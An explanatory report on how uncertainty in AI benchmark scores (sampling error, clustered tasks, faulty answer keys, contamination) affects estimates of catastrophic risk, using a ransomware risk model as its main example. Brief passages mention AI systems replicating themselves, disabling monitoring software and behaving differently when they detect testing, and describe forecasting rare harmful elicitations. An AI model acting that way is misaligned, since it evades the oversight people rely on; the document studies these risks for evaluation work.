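# Uncertainty in AI benchmark results and what it does to estimates of catastrophic risk

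## How does a benchmark score become part of a catastrophe estimate?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure what a model can do. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and a model's score is the share it solves. It is one of the two benchmarks on which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimates of cyber risk. Developers, governments and researchers now use scores like this as evidence about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or help someone cause one, and how much harm would follow. Getting from a score to such an estimate takes five separate inferences, each of which can go wrong in its own way.

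### The basic terms

A capability is something a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. Uplift is how much more a person or group can achieve with an AI model than without it. Researchers can measure uplift directly by having some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. A highly capable model may still provide little uplift. For example, a model that writes excellent attack code may add little to a gang of professionals who already write their own.

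Risk has several meanings, and in economics it often means no more than variability. The sense that matters here comes from safety engineering. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take it from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm. *CENTRY* (2026) reduces the two to a single quantity, the expected harm over a stated period:

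expected harm = Σ p(ω) × h(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, p(ω) is its probability, and h(ω) is the harm it causes. Suppose there is a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage next year, a 20% chance of $1 billion, and a 79% chance of none. The expected harm is 0.01 × $50 billion + 0.20 × $1 billion = $0.7 billion.

The probability in such a sum means little until someone specifies the event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a given interaction with an AI system causes harm from the chance that at least one interaction does during a year. The two can differ greatly. For example, if each conversation has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing serious harm, and people hold ten million independent conversations in a year, the chance that at least one causes serious harm is about 63%.

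"Catastrophe" is defined even more loosely. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), the 2023 safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave as examples thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democratic norms. An accident that killed 50,000 people would count under Anthropic's wording but, on deaths alone, would fall well short of the survey's threshold. So two people who give different probabilities of catastrophe may disagree about the future or may just have different events in mind.

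These definitions also show why a capability score is an indicator of risk and not a measure of it. A score is a percentage of tasks, while a statement of risk needs a probability and an amount of harm. More importantly, risk depends on circumstances that don't affect the score. Suppose a model's developer blocks dangerous requests and likely victims keep their software up to date. Then suppose instead that criminals have downloaded the same model, removed its safeguards and found thousands of neglected systems to attack. The risk is higher in the second situation, but the benchmark score is the same. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, which is an explicit account of the steps from a hazard to a harm, with a number for each step.

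Such an input is called a key risk indicator. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) also consider using uplift studies, reports of real incidents, and red-teaming, in which specialists try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. They choose benchmarks largely for practical reasons. Uplift studies and red-teaming are expensive and apply to one model, which a newer one soon replaces, and there are still too few incident reports for statistics. Benchmarks are cheap and allow comparison across many models, though these advantages don't make them the most direct evidence of the harm.

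### The five links

The chain from score to catastrophe estimate runs as follows.

1. The observed score: the share of tasks that a model solved in a particular test.
2. Ability under good elicitation: what the model can do when someone brings out its full ability with better prompts, tools, software and a larger computing budget.
3. Uplift or autonomous effect: what the model adds to people's efforts outside the test, or what it does there by itself.
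4. The probability of each step on a path to harm.
5. The frequency and size of the harm: how often someone or something sets out on that path, and how much damage follows when the last step succeeds.

Ransomware is a convenient example because its record is long enough to supply rough figures. Criminals break into an organisation's network, encrypt its files and demand payment to restore them. In the version that Murray and colleagues work out in most detail, groups of about ten people with resources of about $1 million attack firms with 75 to 250 employees, entering through known flaws that the firms have not fixed. The attackers copy confidential data before encrypting it so that they can threaten to publish it.

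Suppose a new model's observed score on Cybench is 55% of tasks solved, roughly what the best models managed in late 2025. A gang with its own software and unlimited retries might get more out of the model than the testers did, or less if it lacks the skill. The cyber study cautiously assumes that attackers have full access to whatever dangerous abilities the model has. The next step is to infer uplift, such as whether a model at this level helps the gang repair faulty attack code or attack more firms in a week. Cybench's competition exercises give fairly direct evidence about code repair but almost none about the number of attacks.

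Each step of the attack also has a probability of success, which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Without AI, the study's most likely values are 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for obtaining administrator rights, 85% for finding the valuable systems, 65% for spreading across the network, 90% for collecting data, 90% for keeping control of the intruding software, 85% for getting the data out and 80% for the encryption itself. Multiplied together, they give about 6%. Some of these probabilities depend heavily on the attacker's technical skill, while others depend more on the victim. For example, an isolated backup server can stop an attack from spreading to every machine that matters, however good the attacker's code is.

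The study's most likely values are 10 such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, and a 30% chance that a victim pays. That gives 2,000 attempts a year, about 128 technical successes and about 38 ransoms. At the $100,000 average that these gangs are assumed to aim for, victims pay nearly $4 million a year, before the cost of restoring their systems. This calculation uses only most likely values, so it is useful for little beyond showing the mechanism. The study uses a success rate of about 10%, rather than the 6% used here, when it estimates the number of attempts, and it advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

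AI changes the inputs to this calculation. If a model raised the attempts per group from 200 to 300 and the chance of getting in from 60% to 70% (both increases are invented for illustration), the number of ransoms would rise from 38 to 67. The benchmark score affects this result only through someone's judgment of how much a model with that score would change those two inputs.

Ransom payments of a few million dollars are far from catastrophic. The same five links apply to an attack on a power grid or the release of an engineered virus, but the figures needed for them become scarcer as the harm grows. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies one structure to both cyber attacks and biological weapons. It uses public incident data and tests in simulated networks for cyber attacks, but finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical threshold.

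### Scores in arguments about loss of control

Some catastrophe scenarios have no human attacker. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who run it, and they cannot stop or correct it. Murray and colleagues point out that the usual comparison with a world without AI does not work here, because there is no earlier record of such events to use as a baseline. The model's own effect in the world also replaces uplift in the chain from score to estimate. Scores are then used in the argument in two ways.

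One use of a benchmark score is to support a claim that a model lacks a certain ability. If every path to a loss of control requires that ability, the probability of the whole sequence is close to zero, however likely the other steps are. For this reason, testers have examined whether models can copy themselves to other computers and acquire the resources to keep running. The argument is strong when its premises hold, because it doesn't require an estimate of what the model would try to do. But it no longer applies once a model passes such a test, and *ANCHOR* cites later work in which 11 of 32 systems could already replicate themselves. A pass does not show that a system would copy itself unprompted, or that its operators would fail to notice.

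The other route is to forecast when models will gain the missing ability. Forecasters fit a trend to scores from successive models and extend it to a level that they consider dangerous. The measure may be a benchmark score or a time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. The forecast gives a date with some range around it. Turning that date into a probability of catastrophe requires further judgements about whether a system with that ability would misuse it and whether safeguards would hold, because the trend contains no information on either.

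### The kinds of uncertainty

Writers on risk classify uncertainty with three pairs of terms, one of which is aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, while epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) explains the pair with a coin. Uncertainty about how a single toss will land is aleatoric, but uncertainty about whether the coin is fair is epistemic, because further tosses would help to settle it. In the ransomware example, someone who knew every input exactly would still see 30 payments in one year and 45 in another, by chance. Not knowing the inputs matters far more. The study's range for the number of groups is 1 to 40, and varying that input alone moves the expected number of payments from about 4 to about 150.

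*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that noise that looks irreducible in one model may turn out to follow a pattern in a richer one. For advanced AI, though, Touzet and colleagues consider the uncertainty largely epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge. The historical record is short, outside researchers often cannot examine the systems, and developers produce models by fitting enormous numbers of internal values to data, so they have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour. Epistemic uncertainty can in principle shrink with study, but the most direct data on the worst outcomes would have to come from catastrophes.

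Sampling error and systematic error both affect the test result. Sampling error is chance variation in a score due to the limited number of tasks and attempts. For example, a model that solves 22 of 40 tasks might easily have solved 19 or 25 of another 40 equally hard tasks. Adding tasks reduces sampling error. Systematic error pushes results in one direction and does not shrink as tasks are added. If the solutions were in the model's training data, the score will be too high, and adding a thousand tasks with the same defect will make it look more precise without correcting it.

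The remaining two kinds of uncertainty concern the risk model. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about its numbers, such as whether the chance of getting into a firm's network is 60% or 40%. Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether it has the right steps and links. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their own method leaves out any link between an attack's chance of success and the number of criminals who take it up, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. Widening the range around each number would not add the missing link. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, divides structural uncertainty further into doubts about how a risk model represents what it includes and doubts about what it omits. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that experts dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI risk scenarios and the values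 of the key parameters.

### Three products built on scores

People build at least three different things on benchmark scores, and confusion follows when readers take one for another.

A numerical risk estimate gives a probability or an amount of expected harm for a defined event over a defined period, for example an X% chance of more than $Y in cyber damage in a year. Research groups such as SaferAI, which produced the ransomware figures above, make these estimates, and subject specialists supply many of the numbers. All five links are visible, so a critic can say which number is wrong. The practice is new, and Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on the best available method, even though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods.

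A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards, and a threshold judgement is a yes-or-no decision about whether a model has crossed it. Developers mostly make this judgement themselves, under safety frameworks they have written. The judgement usually covers only the model's ability or uplift. The probability and size of the harm affect it only indirectly, through the choice of where to put the threshold, so a finding that a model has crossed the threshold does not imply any particular probability of disaster.

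People in the field often use "p(doom)" to mean one person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe across all paths combined. Researchers, company executives and forecasters give such figures in interviews and surveys. Benchmark results may well have influenced these figures, but the people giving them need not show any calculation or explain how they got from the results to the estimate.

Panels can also judge risks directly, usually one at a time. In the survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between late 2025 and late 2030, assuming organisations and governments took no additional measures against them. These answers alone do not determine an overall probability, which also depends on how the risks are related. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if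 the risks were independent, but could be as low as 10% if the same underlying events drove them all.

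## How much can a limited number of test questions show?

The 55% Cybench score in the ransomware example represents 22 solved tasks out of 40, few enough for sampling error to matter. Standard statistical methods can estimate the size of that error, but AI researchers have been slow to adopt them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

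### The interval around a score

Suppose the model has a fixed probability p of solving a task of this kind, and each task is an independent trial. Count a solved task as 1 and a failed one as 0. A single result then has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging n independent results divides that variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed score and p, is the square root:

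SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Nobody knows p, so testers use the observed score instead. For a score of 22 out of 40, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) = 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 40% to 70%. The 95% means that if testers calculated such intervals for many tests, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) has strongly influenced current practice in AI evaluation. It recommends that developers report a standard error beside every score. Its formulas rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve.

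Forty results may be too few for the textbook confidence interval to be reliable. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the interval on 80,000 simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, with true success rates they had set themselves. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 questions about using software tools, some intervals extended beyond the possible range of scores and others had zero width.

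When a model solves every task or none, the estimated standard error is zero, so an interval calculated from it has no width. A score of zero would then seem to prove that the model could never solve a task. This matters for risk because a developer might cite such a score as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score p̂, where the standard error comes from p and not from p̂:

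|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Solving this for p gives an interval of about 40% to 69% for 22 successes in 40 tasks, and 0% to about 9% for no successes in 40. The Bayesian method starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 22 successes in 40 tasks, it gives nearly the same range as the Wilson method.

The choice of formula matters a lot when a score is near zero. Near the middle it matters very little, and the bigger problem is that the interval is wide under any formula. An observed score of 55% is compatible with a model that solves 40% of such tasks and with one that solves 69%, and specialists might give quite different estimates of uplift for those two models.

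### Tasks that resemble each other

The calculation so far treats 40 tasks as 40 independent pieces of evidence. But benchmark tasks often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several faults in one program. A model that solves one task in a group is more likely to solve the others, so each further task from that group provides less information.

Suppose each group contains m tasks, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a group's total is the sum of m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances, and each covariance is ρ times the individual variance. Compared with independent tasks, the variance is therefore larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

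design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 40 tasks come in ten groups of four, with a correlation of 0.3 between results in the same group, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9. The 40 tasks then give about as much information as 21 independent ones. The standard error rises from 7.9 to 10.8 points, and the Wilson interval widens to about 35% to 74%.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which make this correction using the correlations in the test's results. He calculated them for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the uncorrected 0.44. The variance was about nine times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

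This correction works poorly when the test contains few groups. In simulations of small grouped tests, Bowyer and colleagues found clustered standard errors unreliable, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every size they tried. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems made by filling in templates. A small maths model's score on 100 problems varied from one draw to the next with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The ordinary interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the true value only 51% of the time.

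Another common method is the bootstrap, in which testers repeatedly redraw samples from their own results to see how much the score varies. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses one for its time horizons. Redrawing whole templates raised the 51% to 85%. No such method can work when all the tasks come from one source, because the results don't show how much sources differ.

Qiu therefore estimates ρ from other data, such as a pilot test or earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The templates had a ρ of about 0.74, so ten problems per template required an interval √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8 times as wide. The wider intervals contained the true value about 93% of the time, but only 76% of the time when the scoring rule gave credit for any success in 16 attempts. The lower figure is relevant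 to cyber risk because a criminal with unlimited retries also needs only one success.

The effect of this grouping varies by benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, and differences between the projects explained only about 3% of the variation in a typical system's results. Qiu calculates that 40 of these tasks, taken from two projects, measure a system's score about as precisely as 26 tasks drawn at random.

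Related test questions are not always labelled as a group. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) used a language-processing tool to measure how similar prompts are in meaning, and found clusters in all 15 test sets and subsets they examined. They then analysed four sets of adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The experiments used two small models and assumed that all prompts in a cluster succeed at the same rate, so the exact factors may not apply elsewhere. Other adversarial tests probably have the same problem, because the people who write them tend to produce many variations on known weaknesses.

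### Accuracy on the test and accuracy beyond it

All these intervals treat the benchmark's tasks as a sample from a larger collection. One could object that Cybench's 40 tasks were not drawn at random from anything. A report from NIST, the US standards institute, helps to settle when this objection is right by distinguishing two quantities (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on exactly the tasks in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance across all potential tasks similar to them.

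Benchmark accuracy is uncertain because language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Generalized accuracy is uncertain for that reason and also because the benchmark's authors might have included easier or harder tasks. Its interval is therefore wider. A formula in Miller's paper shows the two parts. Let x be the model's chance of solving a particular task, σ² the variance between attempts at that task, and K the number of attempts at each of n tasks:

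variance of the score = Var(x) / n + E[σ²] / (nK)

Here Var(x) is the variance of x across tasks, and E[σ²] is the average of σ² over them. The whole sum applies to generalized accuracy, and only the second term applies to benchmark accuracy. Extra attempts shrink the second term, but only extra tasks shrink the first. In Miller's illustration, the chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, which gives Var(x) = 1/12 and E[σ²] = 1/6. With 40 tasks, the standard errors in percentage points are:

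| Attempts per task | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.6 |

Someone estimating risk needs generalized accuracy, because criminals attack real networks rather than the 40 exercises in Cybench. Even with unlimited attempts at each exercise, the 95% interval for generalized accuracy would extend about 9 percentage points either way. This measure covers only tasks similar to those in the benchmark, so it may still be a poor guide to a real attack.

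Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). They compared ordinary averages with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties are random draws from one distribution.

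NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The usual standard error, which testers calculate from the spread of results across questions, gave intervals for benchmark accuracy that were much too wide. It was valid for generalized accuracy, but running each question several times narrowed the intervals, and the mixed models narrowed them further without changing the scores much. Some pairs of language models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then correctly report that a new model beat an old one on the test without good evidence that it would do so on fresh questions.

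The mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on a single question. NIST compares two sets of problems in BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on both, but on the table set their answers to each question were more consistent and their success varied more between questions. A tester who wants more precise scores should therefore add questions to the table set and attempts per question to the logic set. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for language models, so it is risky to assume that questions people find hard will also be hard for a model.

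The extra precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. Arawjo points out that Keller and colleagues analysed only right-or-wrong results, and themselves warn that conventional statistics can do little with very small benchmarks.

Rankings of models also depend on what the tester treats as a sample. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, reanalysed the results of 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They used 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, or 570,000 results for each model. The models formed a clear ranking when they treated all these results as independent, but the ranks overlapped when they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, and any of three models could have ranked fourth. Differences in prompt wording caused much less uncertainty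 than differences between subjects.

### Differences between models

Forecasts of when AI will reach a dangerous level depend on how much scores rise from one model to the next. If the errors in two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is larger than that of either score:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Suppose a second model solves 26 of the 40 tasks, or 65%. Its 10-point lead has a standard error of about 11 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

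When both models have attempted the same tasks, Miller recommends calculating the difference between their scores on each task and then averaging those differences. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and subtracting the scores cancels out this shared difficulty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the standard error of the difference falls to about 7.7 points, which would still be too large for the 10-point lead to be statistically significant.

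Miller also calculates how many questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ between two models, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, the number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the task-by-task differences. In his example V is 1/9, which assumes that testers have eliminated the random variation between attempts. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes 969 questions. The formula can also give the smallest difference that a 40-task test is likely to detect. With one attempt per task, and Miller's other illustrative values, it is about 30 points. Ten attempts per task reduce it to about 17.

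Comparing many models also makes some gaps look statistically significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) corrected for this in one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

For some risks, testers may never observe the failure they are looking for, such as a model explaining how to make a weapon or disabling the software that monitors it. If a test produces no such failures, testers still need to estimate how common they could be.

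Suppose each trial independently has a probability p of failure. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is called the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to show it. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers need about three million clean trials. If they see one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials in total for the same bound.

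Related trials weaken the bound as well. Suppose the 1,000 trials consist of 50 ideas for tricking the model, each in 20 versions, and all versions of an idea either work or fail together. The test then contains only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 6%.

Queries to a language model are cheap, so a developer could run three million of them. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that deployed models process billions of queries a day. A bound of one failure in a billion queries requires three billion trials without a failure. A person or an automatic grader must also judge the answers. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, three million trials will produce about 300 false alarms for people to check. If it misses real failures, the calculated bound will be too low. When each trial is several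 hours of autonomous work by an AI system, even a few thousand trials may be too expensive.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with systems such as aircraft controls. A common target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate this. That would take about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini, and separately Butler and Finelli, published the classic arguments that testing alone cannot demonstrate such high reliability.

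Adding a backup system doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programs written by different teams may fail on the same difficult inputs, and a test long enough to rule that out would be as impractical as the original test.

A Bayesian calculation leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a tester initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1) / (2n + 1), so a thousand clean trials give roughly even odds of another thousand. A tester who started out more optimistic would get better odds, but any confidence about the next million trials after only a thousand would come mainly from the initial belief, which needs some other justification. Aircraft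 engineers can point to detailed specifications and to code they can inspect line by line. Developers of advanced AI have no such blueprint, as Touzet and colleagues observe, so they have less to add to the test results.

A model that produces working attack code once in a million queries would be of little use to a ransomware gang. But such a low rate is a concern when a single failure could be catastrophic, or when so many people use the model that failures happen every day.

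### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three uses only the fact that no trial failed. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, get more information from the same number of queries by measuring how likely each one is to cause a failure, which they call the query's elicitation probability. If a query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous answer, one attempt will almost certainly not reveal it. But researchers who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word can calculate the chance of a specified answer without waiting for it to appear.

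Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The method estimates how high these will be in a much larger set of queries:

1. Calculate the elicitation probability p of every test query and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and, for each one, note the fraction of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against ψ.
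4. Extend the line to a much smaller fraction, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The extreme tail of many distributions follows such a line closely.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, ignoring the minus sign. If the line is straight, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks the remaining exponent by a third, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the dangerous answer about once in 60 attempts, but a tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once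 would almost certainly have seen no failures.

In their main test of misuse, Jones and colleagues used requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a language model write the queries, 100,000 from each prompt, and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000.

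These results are useful for such a long extrapolation, but the errors were sometimes very large. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. An error of that size matters little if both the forecast and the true probability are negligible, but it matters a great deal if the true probability is 10%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of just the highest.

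The method fits its line to just ten queries, so a different test set could give a noticeably different slope, and a small set may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. The published forecasts extend over at most three powers of ten, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six. Most experiments measured the probability of one specified sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for whether an answer would help someone make a weapon.

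The test queries must also resemble the ones people will send. Jones and colleagues considered attackers who do not adapt, but a determined attacker would learn from each refusal and try something new. The model must also behave the same way in use as in the test, which is doubtful if it can detect when it is being tested.

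## What makes a score wrong in ways that more questions cannot fix?

Systematic error, or bias, is the gap between the average score a test would give over many repetitions and the true value. Adding tasks does not reduce it. Here the true value is the share of sound, correctly scored tasks that a model could solve under good elicitation. How closely such tasks relate to real-world danger is a separate question of construct validity.

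### Why a larger test can mislead

Let θ be the true value, S the observed score, and μ the average score over many repetitions. The error in any one test is

S − θ = (S − μ) + (μ − θ)

S − μ is sampling error, which averages zero, and μ − θ is the bias, which is constant. Squaring both sides gives the two squares plus a cross term. The cross term averages zero because it is a constant multiplied by something that averages zero. This leaves

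mean squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose a model's true ability is 55%, but a defect in the test raises its average score to 65%. The table shows how total error (the square root of the mean squared error) changes as the test grows.

| Tasks | Standard error (points) | Total error (points) | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 50% to 80% | about 74% |
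| 400 | 2.4 | 10.3 | 60% to 70% | about 1% |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 63.5% to 66.5% | practically zero |

Using a hundred times as many tasks reduces the total error by only a fifth. The interval becomes ten times narrower, so the result looks far more certain, but the interval now almost never contains the true value. If the bias is 10 points, it contributes more to the total error than sampling error does once the test has more than about 23 tasks.

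### Faulty tasks

A mistake in an answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. FrontierMath is a set of original maths problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, released a corrected version on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. A month earlier, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*.

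Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements, reports that correcting the errors raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. Using the old version would therefore have made little difference to someone choosing between two models, but it would have been more misleading to someone comparing a score with a fixed danger level, because that comparison depends on the score itself.

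Programming benchmarks have similar faults. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a problem in real software and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, so the sample was not random. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

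At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not specify, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. One set of tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed.

The faulty 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. The 362 tasks outside the audit probably contain fewer faults of this kind, because o3 usually solved them. But auditing failures is a poor way to find the opposite fault, tests so lax that a wrong solution passes, because a model tends to succeed on tasks with such tests.

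OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working under human supervision judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

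Overly strict tests, vague descriptions and misleading instructions lower scores, while tests that check too little raise them by passing incomplete work. Such lax tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by an independent auditor, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Lax tests don't make a task unsolvable, and subtracting those tasks from OpenAI's counts leaves about 23% to 25%, which is closer to the independent auditor's range than OpenAI's full counts are.

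The best published score was 80.3%, but no model could score above about 77% if all those remaining tasks were impossible. The top-scoring model must have passed some tasks that the auditors considered too strict or too vague, either by guessing what the tests required or by already knowing the answer.

A simple formula shows how strict and lax scoring combine. Let p be the model's true ability, r the chance that the scoring rejects a correct solution, and a the chance that it accepts a wrong one:

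average score = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Suppose r is 20% and a is 5%. A model with a true ability of 10% then scores 12.5% on average, because lax tests accept some of its wrong answers. A model with a true ability of 90% scores only 72.5%, mostly because strict tests reject some of its correct answers. An 80-point gain in ability therefore raises the score by only 60 points, so a forecaster who takes the scores at face value will expect models to reach a given level of ability later than they actually do.

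Anyone who knows r and a can work back from the score to the ability:

p = (average score − a) / (1 − r − a)

If the scoring never accepts wrong solutions but rejects between 10% and 30% of correct ones, an average score of 55% implies a true ability between 61% and 79%. That range comes from not knowing the exact rejection rate, and sampling error widens it further.

### Leaked answers and selective reporting

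Developers train models on public text, which may include a benchmark's questions and solutions. Researchers call this contamination, and it raises scores. Suppose a model with a true ability of 55% has memorised the solutions to 8 of 40 tasks. It will solve those 8 and, on average, 17.6 of the other 32, for a score of 64%.

OpenAI found clear signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from public software projects. It had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. Because GPT-5 had the solutions, another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models being questioned could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

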